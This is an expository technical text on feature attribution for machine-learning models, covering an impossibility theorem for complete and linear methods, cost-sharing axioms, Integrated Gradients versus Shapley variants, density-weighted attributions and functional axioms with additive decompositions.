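An applicant who sees a score of 0.4 for income may conclude that earning slightly more would improve her result. She is using a feature's score to infer how the output responds when that feature changes. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that, for a large group of methods, such inferences can do no better than random guessing.

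The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- A method is *complete* if the scores add up to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, the gap between the prediction and the average prediction. This is efficiency with the average as the reference score.
- A method is *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum $f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. This is narrower than the linearity axiom because it applies only to models without interactions.

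Together, the two properties fix the scores for every model of this additive form:

$$\phi_i = f_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[f_i(X_i)].$$

SHAP with marginal removal has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which moves all features along a straight line. The preprint *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) leaves conditional removal for later work.

The theorem also requires the class of models to be rich enough to include ones that behave in a given way near the applicant and differently elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models don't, because a linear model has the same slope everywhere.

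A simple example shows the idea of the proof. Let $x$ be the difference between a person's income and the applicant's, in thousands. A fifth of past applicants earn within one thousand of her, evenly spread on both sides, and the rest earn much more or much less. Model A returns $x$ for people within one thousand of her and a constant $k$ for everyone else. Model B returns $-x$ for people within one thousand of her and the same $k$ for everyone else. Both return 0 for the applicant herself, and both have an average output of $0.8k$, so in both models

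$$\phi_{\text{income}} = 0 - 0.8k.$$

If $k = -0.5$, income scores 0.4 in both models, although a small raise would increase A's output and reduce B's. If $k = 0.5$, income scores −0.4 in both. The score here depends entirely on the models' outputs for people with very different incomes.

The two models jump suddenly at the edge of the range, but a neural network could use steep slopes instead. Adding other features doesn't help the user tell the models apart. If we add the same separate terms for age and postcode to both models, linearity keeps income's score unchanged and gives age and postcode the same scores in A and B, so the user sees two identical lists.

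Suppose a user who sees these scores concludes with probability $h$ that a small raise would help. She is right about model A with probability $h$ and about model B with probability $1 - h$. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if she ignored the scores and tossed a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues measure a rule for reading the scores by its *sensitivity*, the probability of a correct conclusion when the behaviour in question is present, and its *specificity*, the probability of a correct conclusion when it is absent. Both are worst cases over all models in the class. The general proof starts with any two behaviours near the applicant and adjusts the models elsewhere until their scores match. No rule can then have a sensitivity and specificity that add up to more than 1.

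Linearity prevents a method from giving models A and B different income scores. Completeness alone would prevent this if income were the only feature, but with several features it fixes only the total of the scores, so a method could in principle change the income score and adjust the other features' scores to compensate.

This result concerns the worst case and doesn't imply that SHAP's scores are misleading for most trained models. Under marginal removal, an unused feature always scores zero, so an auditor who sees a nonzero exact score for the postcode can still conclude that the model uses it somewhere.

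### Experiments and direct queries

Bilodeau and colleagues tested the methods on neural networks to see whether the problem also affects trained models. A threshold turns a feature's score into a conclusion, for example that the feature matters if its score exceeds 0.1. Varying the threshold produces a curve that shows the rate of correct detections at each rate of false alarms. Random guessing produces a diagonal line.

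The curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often close to that line. The paper doesn't report the area under them, so it's hard to say exactly how far each method fell short. The experiments still suggest that the failures aren't limited to specially constructed models like A and B.

They suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model. For models A and B, one query with a slightly higher income is enough to show whether the output rises. Two of the tasks they consider need more queries: *recourse*, which means finding a change that would improve a person's outcome, and detecting *spurious features*, which affect a model's output although they shouldn't. For these, a user can draw many inputs near the person's own and count how often the output changes in the relevant way.

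Suppose 1% of the possible changes to an application would lead to approval. The probability that 300 random queries miss all of them is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, however complicated the model is. By comparison, estimating marginal Shapley values for ten features with 100 orderings of the features and 100 reference applicants takes about 100,000 evaluations of the model.

Direct queries require access to the model, which an applicant usually lacks. Each query also covers only one question, so a user who doesn't yet know what to look for learns less from queries than from a list of scores. But the theorem undermines that use of the list too if the user reads the scores as effects of small changes.

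### Replies to the theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a theorem about what a user can infer from attribution methods that are complete and linear. Sarpong and Commey wrongly describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear, so the two conditions are compatible.

Defenders of Shapley values can again reply that the scores measure the gap between a prediction and the average, and that 0.4 is the correct gap in both models above. This is a fair answer to the objection that the scores are wrong, but applicants and developers often want to know what would happen if a feature changed.

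*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) responds with a method outside the theorem's scope. The method ranks the internal parts of a language model, such as individual neurons, instead of input features. At each training step, it picks a random number $k$, mostly keeps the $k$ highest-ranked parts and largely replaces the activity of the others with their activity on a different input. It then adjusts the ranking to preserve the model's original behaviour as well as possible.

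Arora and colleagues give two reasons why the theorem doesn't apply. First, their method produces an ordering, which stays the same if one adds a constant to every score, so completeness and linearity don't constrain it. Second, it directly optimises a task the user specifies, which is what Bilodeau and colleagues recommended.

The second reason is more convincing. The new method avoids the theorem because it doesn't derive its ordering from complete and linear scores. Ranking alone wouldn't avoid it, because models A and B have the same SHAP scores, and sorting those scores would give both models the same ranking. After one step of basic gradient descent, the new method's scores equal, on average, a version of Integrated Gradients, so any advantage must come from further training.

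The method led the public leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well methods find the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour. It averaged 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark measures how well the behaviour survives when only the highest-ranked parts remain intact, which is very close to what the method optimises. The result therefore supports the advice to optimise for a stated task, but it doesn't show that the method's ranking of model parts would be useful for other questions.

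In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) attribute more of the problem to the models. They start with the models that a user considers possible and that agree with the prediction she has seen. An explanation is *informative* if the set of these models that also agree with it is simpler. They measure simplicity with Rademacher complexity, which captures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. For a linear model, the prediction and the gradient (the slope in each direction) together determine the whole function, so the gradient is highly informative.

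For decision trees in general, SHAP with marginal removal is provably not informative, but it becomes informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow. Gradients, which are linear but not complete, also fail when the model could be any differentiable function, because one can change such a function in a tiny region around the applicant to give it any slope there without changing its values at other sampled points. Giving up completeness is therefore not enough to make an explanation informative about a complex model as a whole, although the gradient correctly describes the effect of very small changes.

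Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose how simple or stable their models are, or provide explanations that hold throughout a region around the applicant. They call current explanations of single predictions "meaningless" without such information, and doubt that these would be appropriate under Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which they cite as establishing a right to an explanation. Calling them meaningless goes further than their definition supports. A nonzero marginal score for the postcode rules out every tree that ignores the postcode. The set of remaining trees may be just as complex as the original set, so the score counts as uninformative under their definition, but it is still enough to answer the auditor's question.

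## Axioms stated on the function: earlier proposals

The Shapley value satisfies all four axioms in every game, but the corresponding statements about the model can still be false. One remedy is to state axioms directly as conditions on the model's function $f$. Economists had already done this for dividing shared costs, and machine-learning researchers adopted many of their conditions.

### How economists divide a shared cost

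In Shapley's games, a player either takes part or doesn't. But costs often depend on how much each participant orders. Suppose two departments order $x_1$ and $x_2$ units of the same good at a joint cost of $f(x_1, x_2)$. A cost-sharing method specifies how to divide this cost between them for any cost function and any orders. Economists can state conditions directly on $f$. Under the *dummy* condition, a department whose order never affects the cost pays nothing. Under *additivity*, if the cost is a purchase price plus a delivery charge, each department's share of the total is its share of the price plus its share of the charge.

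Friedman and Moulin (1999), in *Three methods to share joint costs or surplus*, studied methods that meet both conditions and considered four more:

- **Scale invariance.** The shares don't depend on the units in which a department counts its order.
- **Demand monotonicity.** A department that orders more never pays less.
- **Average cost pricing.** If the cost depends only on the total ordered, each department pays in proportion to its order.
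- **Upper bound.** In the same situation, there is a cap on each department's share.

For example, take the earlier function $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ as the cost, with orders of 5 and 1. Three well-known methods divide the total of 216 as follows:

| Method | Share for 5 units | Share for 1 unit | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | 170 | 46 | scale invariance, demand monotonicity |
| Aumann–Shapley | 180 | 36 | scale invariance, average cost pricing |
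| serial cost sharing | 212 | 4 | demand monotonicity, upper bound |

*Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing* (Moulin, 2002) describes the Shapley–Shubik method as applying the Shapley formula to the costs that groups of departments would face on their own. The Aumann–Shapley method raises both orders from zero in a fixed proportion and charges each department for the cost that its own increases add. Serial cost sharing raises the orders at the same speed until the smaller one is complete, and the larger department pays for the rest. The serial shares therefore depend on the units used to count the orders. If the larger department counted its order as one box of five, the shares would become 180 and 36.

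No method can meet all four conditions. According to the working-paper version, *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (1995), the three pairs in the table are the only combinations of the four compatible with additivity and dummy.

### From cost shares to attributions

Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, applied these ideas to changes in any known quantity. In their example, a firm's spending on foreign supplies is the amount bought times the price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the slope at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5 instead of 86. The Shapley–Shubik method gives about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

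Attribution is more general than cost sharing in two ways. The change can start from any baseline, not just zero, and $f$ may fall as a variable rises, so scores can be negative.

Sundararajan and Najmi restated the conditions for machine-learning models. For an input $x$ and a baseline $b$, they include:

- **Dummy.** An unused feature scores zero.
- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to $f(x) - f(b)$. For conditional removal, the average output replaces $f(b)$.
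- **Linearity.** If a model is a weighted sum of two others, each feature's score is the same weighted sum of its scores in those two.
- **Affine scale invariance.** Changing a feature's units or zero point, and adjusting the model to match, leaves every score the same.
- **Demand monotonicity.** If $f$ never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature's value in the input never lowers its score.

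They also include the version of symmetry described earlier, which covers interchangeable features with equal input values and equal baseline values. Their proportionality condition corresponds to average cost pricing.

Affine scale invariance requires temperature to get the same score whether a model takes it in Fahrenheit or Celsius. Suppose a model predicts 5 more bicycle rentals for each extra degree Fahrenheit. On a day at 68°F, with a baseline of 50°F, temperature scores 90. The equivalent Celsius model adds 9 rentals per degree, so the change from 10°C to 20°C also scores 90. A method that reported only the slope would give 5 for one model and 9 for the other. The condition assumes that the user converts the baseline too. Software that always uses zero as the baseline would give temperature a score of 340 in Fahrenheit and 180 in Celsius.

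### Which methods meet the conditions

With an arbitrary baseline, the Shapley–Shubik method becomes baseline Shapley, the Shapley value under baseline removal. The Aumann–Shapley method becomes Integrated Gradients, the straight-line method described earlier:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b + t(x - b)\big)\,dt.$$

It requires a model with slopes, so it doesn't work for decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps.

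| Condition | Baseline Shapley | Conditional Shapley | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy | yes | no | yes |
| Efficiency | yes | yes, relative to the average | yes |
| Linearity | yes | yes (disputed) | yes |
| Symmetry | yes | no | yes |
| Affine scale invariance | yes | yes | yes |
| Demand monotonicity | yes | no | no |
| Proportionality | no | does not apply | yes |

Conditional Shapley violates demand monotonicity in one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples. A model gives 100 points for a job and 1 point for a home, and three kinds of applicant are equally common: those with both, those with only a job and those with only a home. For an applicant with a job but no home, the home feature receives an attribution of about 16.1. If she also has a home, the attribution falls to about −7.9, even though the home adds a point to her score. This happens because everyone without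 a home in these data has a job, so knowing that an applicant has no home raises her expected score.

Sundararajan and Najmi also claim that conditional Shapley violates linearity, but their example doesn't show this. It treats one model as having only the feature $y$, another as having only $x$, and their sum as having both. If both features are players in all three games, $y$ scores 11.25 in the first model, 2 in the second and 13.25 in the sum, as linearity requires.

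Integrated Gradients violates demand monotonicity. Suppose a bank lends the smaller of two limits, one set by income and one by savings, and both limits are zero at the baseline. If the income limit is 1 and the savings limit is 2, the income limit is the smaller all along the straight line from the baseline, so it scores 1 and the savings limit scores 0. If the income limit rises to 3, the loan increases to 2, but the savings limit now scores 2 and the income limit's score falls to 0. Under baseline Shapley, each limit's score rises from 1/2 to 1.

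(Sundararajan and Najmi print baseline Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for the smaller of 5 and 1. Their own definition gives 1/2 each, because the minimum is 0 whenever either feature is at its baseline.)

Demand monotonicity matters most in fields where people already know which way a feature should push the result. *Explaining Risks* (2025), a paper on financial models, describes monotonicity as one of the most important kinds of domain knowledge in finance. It chooses baseline Shapley on the grounds that this version preserves axioms better than others.

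### Two methods for the same function

Take the model $f = x_1x_2^2$, with an input of $(1,1)$ and a baseline of $(0,0)$. Under baseline removal, either feature alone is worth 0 and both are worth 1, so each scores 1/2. On the straight line, both features equal $t$. The slope is $t^2$ in the direction of $x_1$ and $2t^2$ in the direction of $x_2$, so Integrated Gradients gives

$$\int_0^1 t^2\,dt = \tfrac13 \quad\text{and}\quad \int_0^1 2t^2\,dt = \tfrac23.$$

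For a product of powers with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients divides the output among the features in proportion to their exponents, while baseline Shapley divides it equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, consider the equal split naive. In their example, baseline Shapley gives each of two features half of the output, although one is raised to the power of 100 and the other to the power of 1.

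The exponents are a weaker guide if $x_2$ is a yes-or-no feature. Then $x_2^2$ equals $x_2$ for every applicant, so $x_1x_2^2$ and $x_1x_2$ return the same output. Baseline Shapley gives each feature 1/2 in both models, but Integrated Gradients gives $x_2$ a score of 2/3 for $x_1x_2^2$ and 1/2 for $x_1x_2$. The difference comes from the models' outputs at values such as 0.5, which no applicant has. For images, however, Sundararajan and Najmi see an advantage in the straight line that Integrated Gradients follows. With a black baseline, the points on that line are darker versions of the same picture, whereas baseline Shapley uses less realistic mixtures of black pixels and original ones.

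Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients both satisfy dummy, efficiency, linearity, symmetry and affine scale invariance, so stating these conditions on the function instead of the game doesn't determine which scores to use. Sundararajan and Najmi claim that, under some technical assumptions, adding demand monotonicity to linearity, dummy, symmetry and affine scale invariance leaves only baseline Shapley, while adding proportionality instead leaves only Integrated Gradients.

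Their proof turns any attribution problem into two cost-sharing problems. Affine scale invariance lets them move the baseline to zero and reverse any feature whose value lies below its baseline. They then write the model as the difference between two functions that never decrease as a feature increases, and linearity lets them subtract the scores. For example, $x_1x_2 - 2x_1$ is the difference between $x_1x_2$ and $2x_1$. At $(1,1)$, baseline Shapley gives these two functions scores of $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(2, 0)$, so the original model's scores are $(-\tfrac32, \tfrac12)$. Because the scores for the two cost-sharing problems are unique, the model's scores are too.

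Other researchers have challenged this step. Sun and Sundararajan suspected in 2011 that the economists' theorems would need some modification before they applied to attribution. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) criticised the uniqueness proofs for Integrated Gradients because the two settings differ too much to carry results across directly. For instance, attributions can be negative, unlike cost shares. Their own theorem adds an explicit condition that no score is negative if the model's output never falls on the way from the baseline to the input. Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies this condition along with linearity, efficiency, affine scale invariance and proportionality. Their theorems don't cover the uniqueness claim for baseline Shapley, which relies on the same reduction to cost sharing.

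Affine scale invariance also closes a gap in an earlier claim that Integrated Gradients is the only symmetric method that uses a single path. Symmetry restricts the path only when two features have equal input values and equal baseline values, so a method could follow the straight line in those cases and another route in all others. Affine scale invariance rules this out by requiring the path to keep the same shape, apart from stretching, for every input and baseline.

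Even if the proof is sound, the extra conditions may not help a user choose between the methods for a particular model. For $x_1x_2^2$ with positive inputs and a zero baseline, both methods raise a feature's score when that feature rises, so both satisfy demand monotonicity. Proportionality doesn't apply, because the output isn't a function of $x_1 + x_2$. The user can choose between 1/2 and 2/3 only by deciding how a method should treat other models.

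Sun and Sundararajan saw this as a reason to look for uniqueness within narrower classes of functions. They proved that the two methods agree for every input and baseline exactly when the model is the sum of a multilinear function, in which no feature is multiplied by itself, and a separate function of each feature. The spending example belongs to this class, but $x_1x_2^2$ doesn't. Within this class, only one method satisfies dummy, additivity, affine scale invariance, equal treatment of the variables and a condition on the signs of the scores.

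### Three kinds of axiom

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, separate the conditions that connect a model to its game from those that connect the game to the scores. Combining the two gives conditions that connect the model directly to the scores:

| | Input to game | Game to explanation | Input to explanation |
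|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy | if $f$ ignores a feature, the feature never changes $v$ | if a feature never changes $v$, it scores 0 | if $f$ ignores a feature, it scores 0 |
| Efficiency | $v$(all) − $v$(none) is $f(x) - f(b)$ | the scores add up to $v$(all) − $v$(none) | the scores add up to $f(x) - f(b)$ |
| Linearity | adding models adds their games | adding games adds their scores | adding models adds their scores |

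The middle column contains game-level axioms, which the Shapley value always satisfies. Yeh and colleagues prove that if a removal rule meets the conditions in the left column, the method meets those in the right column. The proof chains the statements in each row.

The theorem makes it easier to find why a method fails an axiom. Conditional Shapley fails the dummy condition in the left column because an unused feature can change the game, so dividing the payoff differently wouldn't fix the cause. The separation also works for other rules, such as the Banzhaf value, which satisfies dummy and linearity in the middle column. With baseline removal, it therefore satisfies both in the right column too, though not efficiency. Gevaert and Saeys later developed this approach into a more general set of functional axioms.

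Meeting the conditions in the left and middle columns is sufficient but not necessary for meeting those in the right column. Integrated Gradients meets all the conditions in the right column without building a game from coalitions of features.

### Weighting the output by how common the input is

Yeh and colleagues used this framework to design a new removal rule. They wanted to avoid both the unrealistic inputs of baseline removal and the unwanted credit of conditional removal, so they stated the input-to-game conditions for the model $f$ and the data density $p$ together. The density $p(x)$ measures how common inputs like $x$ are. Only one game meets all their conditions:

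$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S})\,p(x_S, b_{\bar S}).$$

They call the resulting method Joint Baseline Shapley. It applies baseline Shapley to the product of $f$ and $p$, so its scores add up to $f(x)p(x) - f(b)p(b)$.

In the proof, one condition limits $v(S)$ to inputs that keep the applicant's values for the features in $S$. The dummy condition and a condition on the empty coalition (which Yeh and colleagues call "Null Player", though it isn't the null axiom) then narrow these to the single input $(x_S, b_{\bar S})$. Linearity in both $f$ and $p$ makes $v(S)$ proportional to the product of $f$ and $p$ at that input, and efficiency fixes the scale. Yeh and colleagues' version of efficiency already requires a density-weighted total, so the theorem doesn't justify using one.

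The main benefit is robustness. If the difference between two models is small when weighted by density, the worth of every coalition also differs only slightly, so altering the model on rare inputs can't change the scores much. Baseline and conditional removal lack this protection. Conditional removal also uses the density, but it divides by how common the kept values are, which cancels the protection when those values are rare.

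Yeh and colleagues tested this on a network that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. They had deliberately made the network biased by sex, and then retrained it to reverse the effect of sex on unusual inputs. The retrained network's predictions still matched the original's on more than 99% of test points. The score for sex became negative under baseline and marginal removal, fell by more than half under two versions of conditional removal, and fell only slightly under the joint-baseline method. The test favors the joint-baseline method because the retraining targeted inputs with a low estimated density, which that method discounts.

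The method also takes less computation than conditional removal. Yeh and colleagues estimate the density by training a classifier to distinguish real data from artificial mixtures of inputs and baselines. For a set of images, training the classifier took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds for a model for conditional removal.

The drawback is that the scores are much harder to read. Take the earlier scorecard, $x_1 + x_1x_2$, for an applicant with a job and a home and a baseline of neither:

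| Features present | Output | Share of past applicants | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| job | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| home | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| both | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The job scores 0.45 and the home 0.35, whereas baseline Shapley gives 1.5 and 0.5. The applicant is two points ahead of the baseline, but the new scores add up to 0.8, which is not measured in points. For continuous features, the total also depends on the units. Changing a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius multiplies the density and every score by 1.8, which preserves the ranking but violates affine scale invariance.

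A feature can also get credit for making an applicant more or less typical. An applicant with only a home scores 0 on the scorecard, as does the baseline applicant, so the home feature's attribution is 0. If the bank adds 10 points to everyone's result, the baseline's value becomes 10 × 0.4 = 4 and this applicant's becomes 10 × 0.1 = 1, so the home feature's attribution becomes 1 − 4 = −3. By linearity, −3 is also the home feature's attribution in a model that uses no features and returns 10 for everyone.

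This doesn't violate Yeh and colleagues' own dummy condition, which guarantees a zero score only if neither the model nor the density depends on the feature. They suggest that researchers restate earlier debates about these axioms to take the density into account. That makes sense for someone who wants to explain the output and the typicality of an input together. But an auditor can't take a nonzero score for the postcode as proof that the model uses it, which she could do under baseline removal.

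The weighting is also a problem for unusual applicants. If an applicant's density is close to zero, her scores add up to roughly $-f(b)p(b)$, whether the model's output for her is high or low.

An image experiment by Yeh and colleagues supports the view that the joint-baseline method explains something other than the model's output. They removed the highest-scoring pixels step by step and measured how quickly a chosen quantity fell, with lower numbers meaning a faster fall. When that quantity was the output multiplied by the density, the joint-baseline method did best, at 0.207, compared with 0.27 for baseline Shapley and 0.348 for conditional Shapley. When it was the output alone, baseline Shapley did best, at 0.504, compared with 0.549 for the joint-baseline method and 0.556 for conditional Shapley.

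## Functional axioms: guarantees about the model itself

Yeh and colleagues' theorem requires the user to check a removal rule against its conditions one by one. Gevaert and Saeys offer a shorter method in a December 2024 preprint. They show that any removal rule splits a model into terms, one for each set of features. We can learn a good deal about what the scores can prove by checking whether this split contains unnecessary interactions.

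They state their guarantees as functional axioms, which constrain attributions in terms of the model's function instead of the game built from it.

### The four functional axioms

In all four axioms, the removal rule stays fixed, including its baseline or reference data.

*Functional Null* requires an unused feature to score zero for every input.

*Functional Dummy* is about additive features. A feature $i$ is additive if the model has the form

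$$f(x) = g(x_i) + h(\text{the other features}).$$

The score of an additive feature must depend only on $g$. Two applicants with the same value of the feature then get the same score for it, even if their other features differ.

*Functional Symmetry* requires two interchangeable features to get equal scores whenever their values in the input are equal.

*Functional Anonymity* requires that reordering the features reorders their scores in the same way. For example, if features 2 and 3 trade roles in the model and trade values in the applicant's data, their scores must trade too. This axiom implies Functional Symmetry. If features 2 and 3 are interchangeable in the model and have equal values, trading them changes neither the model nor the applicant, so their scores must be equal.

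An auditor can use the axioms to draw conclusions about a model from its scores:

| If the method satisfies | and the exact scores show | then the model |
|---|---|---|
| Functional Null | a nonzero score for the postcode | uses the postcode |
| Functional Dummy | different income scores for two applicants with the same income | combines income with some other feature |
| Functional Symmetry | different scores for rent and phone payments with equal values | does not treat the two alike |

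The reverse conclusions don't follow. The postcode may get a score of zero even though the model uses it, because the bank chose a baseline with the applicant's own postcode. And if everyone with the same income gets the same income score, income may still interact with a feature that doesn't vary among those applicants.

The second row also needs care when the reference data are sampled. Under marginal removal, comparing an applicant with a reference row $r$ gives an additive feature a score of $g(x_i) - g(r_i)$. The averages are equal if the software uses the same rows for both applicants. If it draws new rows for each, the averages will differ slightly by chance, and an auditor could mistake the difference for an interaction.

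Gevaert and Saeys offer the axioms as descriptions of how a method behaves, not as requirements for every good method. An auditor checking whether the software reads the postcode needs a method that satisfies Functional Null, while an investigator looking for proxies wants one that doesn't. They can still agree on which methods satisfy it. People usually cite the Shapley axioms, by contrast, as reasons why everyone should use the same formula.

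The functional axioms are easy to confuse with the game-level ones because their names are so similar. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* lists "uninformativeness" among the four properties that it says only the Shapley framework satisfies. It defines this property in terms of a feature that never changes the prediction, which is Functional Null, but Shapley's theorem uses the game-level null axiom. With this substitution, the uniqueness claim no longer follows, because Integrated Gradients also satisfies all four properties when they are stated in terms of the model.

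### An additive feature whose score depends on another feature

Conditional removal violates Functional Null. In the earlier example, where $f = x_1$, it gave credit to a postcode that the model doesn't use. Conditional removal also violates Functional Dummy, even if the model uses every feature.

Gevaert and Saeys use the model $f = x_1 + x_2$ to show this. Let $x_1$ be an applicant's income and $x_2$ her savings. As before, the two are jointly normal with correlation $\sigma$, and each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Both features are additive. People with her income have average savings of $\sigma x_1$, so conditional removal gives

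$$v(\varnothing) = 0, \quad v(\{1\}) = (1+\sigma)x_1, \quad v(\{2\}) = (1+\sigma)x_2, \quad v(\{1,2\}) = x_1 + x_2.$$

Income adds $(1+\sigma)x_1$ if it joins first and $x_1 - \sigma x_2$ if it joins second. The average of the two is

$$\phi_1 = x_1 + \frac{\sigma(x_1 - x_2)}{2},$$

which depends on her savings. With a correlation of 0.8, three applicants who all have an income of 1 get these scores:

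| Savings | Output | Income's score (conditional) | Savings' score (conditional) | Income's score (marginal) | Savings' score (marginal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.4 | −0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1 | 2 |

The model adds the same amount for income in all three cases, but under conditional removal the income score is more than twice as high for the applicant with the least savings as for the one with the most. The applicant with the least has exactly average savings, which add nothing to the output but score −0.4. Someone who knew only her income would have expected savings of 0.8, so learning the true figure lowers the expected output.

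These scores are a defensible summary of what each fact reveals, but they would be confusing on a notice to applicants. If the bank had told everyone that it simply adds income and savings, two applicants with equal incomes who compared their notices would reasonably suspect that it had treated those incomes differently.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP has the same weakness. For example, a tree might implement a scorecard that gives one point for having a job and one for owning a home by splitting on the job first. In the population used earlier, half the applicants have a job, half own a home and 40% have both. For an applicant with both, home ownership contributes 0.5 if it is added before the job and 0.2 if it is added after, so its attribution is the average, 0.35. For a homeowner without a job, the contributions are 0.5 and 0.8, so the attribution is 0.65. Yet owning a home adds exactly one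 point to each applicant's score, and marginal removal attributes 0.5 to it in both cases.

### How a removal rule splits a model into terms

A removal rule produces a function for every set of features one might keep. If it keeps none, the function is a constant. The term for a single feature is what keeping that feature adds to the constant. The term for a pair is what keeping both adds beyond the constant and the two single terms, and so on for larger sets. In general, the term for a set $T$ is

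$$f_T = \sum_{L \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|L|}\,P_{\bar L}(f),$$

where $P_{\bar L}(f)$ is, as before, the model after the rule has removed every feature outside $L$. The terms for all sets, including the constant, add up to $f$. Gevaert and Saeys call this the canonical additive decomposition.

This is the calculation that broke a game into unanimity games, applied to functions instead of numbers. If the game measures the model's output, the value of $f_T$ at the applicant's input is the weight of the unanimity game for $T$. The Shapley value divides each weight equally among the members of the set, so

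$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{f_T(x)}{|T|}.$$

Take the model $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_2x_3$, with an input of $(3, 4, 5)$ and a baseline of zero. The terms are the three parts of the formula:

| Term | Value | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Share of $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| $x_2x_3$ | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| total | 27 | 3 | 14 | 10 |

The terms don't always match the written formula so neatly. With a baseline of 1 for every feature, the same model becomes

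$$f = 3 + (x_1 - 1) + 2(x_2 - 1) + (x_3 - 1) + (x_2 - 1)(x_3 - 1).$$

At $(3, 4, 5)$ these terms are 3, 2, 6, 4 and 12, and the scores are 2, 12 and 10. Now $x_3$ has its own term, but in the original formula it appears only in a product. Both formulas give the model's output for every input. So a model's exact formula doesn't determine how much of its output comes from a feature alone and how much from an interaction.

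The removal rule determines the terms, and the weights determine how they are divided among the features. With the zero baseline, leave-one-out gives each feature the full value of every term that includes it. The scores are 3, 24 and 20, which sum to 47 because the product term is counted twice. Adding each feature to the empty set gives it only its single-feature term, so the scores are 3, 4 and 0. The Banzhaf value gives each feature in a $k$-feature term $1/2^{k-1}$ of that term. This matches the Shapley value for pairs but leaves part of any larger term unassigned.

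We can also get a removal rule from a decomposition by deleting every term that includes any of the removed features. The remaining terms depend only on the features kept, and removing nothing leaves the model unchanged, so this meets both of Gevaert and Saeys's conditions for a removal rule. Choosing a removal rule is therefore the same as choosing how to decompose the model.

*Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) takes up this result to design a game for a particular kind of model. A product-kernel model compares a new applicant with stored examples. Each comparison multiplies one similarity factor per feature, and the prediction is a weighted sum of these products. To remove a feature, the method replaces its factor with 1. It needs no baseline or reference data, and the terms have a simple formula. If example $j$ has weight $\alpha_j$ and similarity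 factors $k_{ij}$, then

$$f_T = \sum_j \alpha_j \prod_{i \in T} (k_{ij} - 1).$$

The paper treats each term as a claim about the model's structure that a user can inspect separately. The terms can reveal effects that cancel out in a feature's score. Suppose a model returns 1 if exactly one of two yes-or-no features equals 1, and 0 otherwise. Its formula is $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$. With an input of $(1,1)$ and a baseline of zero, both features score 0. The terms are 1 for each feature and −2 for the pair, which shows that either feature alone would raise the output but the two together leave it unchanged. With thirty features there would be more than a billion terms, so a full list is practical only for small models or models with few interactions.

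### Minimal decompositions

For the model $x_1 + x_2$, conditional removal gives the terms

$$f_{\{1\}} = (1+\sigma)x_1, \qquad f_{\{2\}} = (1+\sigma)x_2, \qquad f_{\{1,2\}} = -\sigma(x_1 + x_2).$$

(The preprint prints the last term without its minus sign. The terms would then not add up to the model.)

The model has no interaction, but this decomposition contains an interaction term, which cancels the excess that correlation has added to the single-feature terms. Each feature's score includes half of the interaction term, so the income score depends partly on savings.

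A decomposition is *minimal* if it contains no unnecessary interactions. For any set of features $T$, if $f$ can be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one feature in $T$, then $f_T$ must be zero. For example, $x_1 + x_2$ is a sum of two functions that each use only one feature, so a minimal decomposition has no term for the pair.

The definition limits interactions, not the number of terms. The decomposition with a baseline of 1 has more terms than the original formula but is still minimal, because its additional term uses $x_3$, which any formula for that model must include.

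Baseline removal always gives a minimal decomposition. For two features, the interaction term compares two changes in the output. One is the change when $x_1$ moves from its baseline to its actual value while $x_2$ has its actual value. The other is the change from the same move while $x_2$ stays at its baseline. The interaction term is the first change minus the second. If part of the model uses only $x_1$, it adds the same amount to both changes, so it cancels and contributes nothing to the interaction. A part that uses only $x_2$ adds nothing to either change. Similarly, for any set $T$, if part of a model ignores a feature in $T$, its values with and without that feature enter the sum in pairs that cancel.

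Marginal removal is also minimal, whether or not the features are correlated, because each of its terms is the average of the corresponding baseline terms over the reference rows, and so is zero if they are all zero. Conditional removal is minimal if the features are independent, since it then gives the same game as marginal removal.

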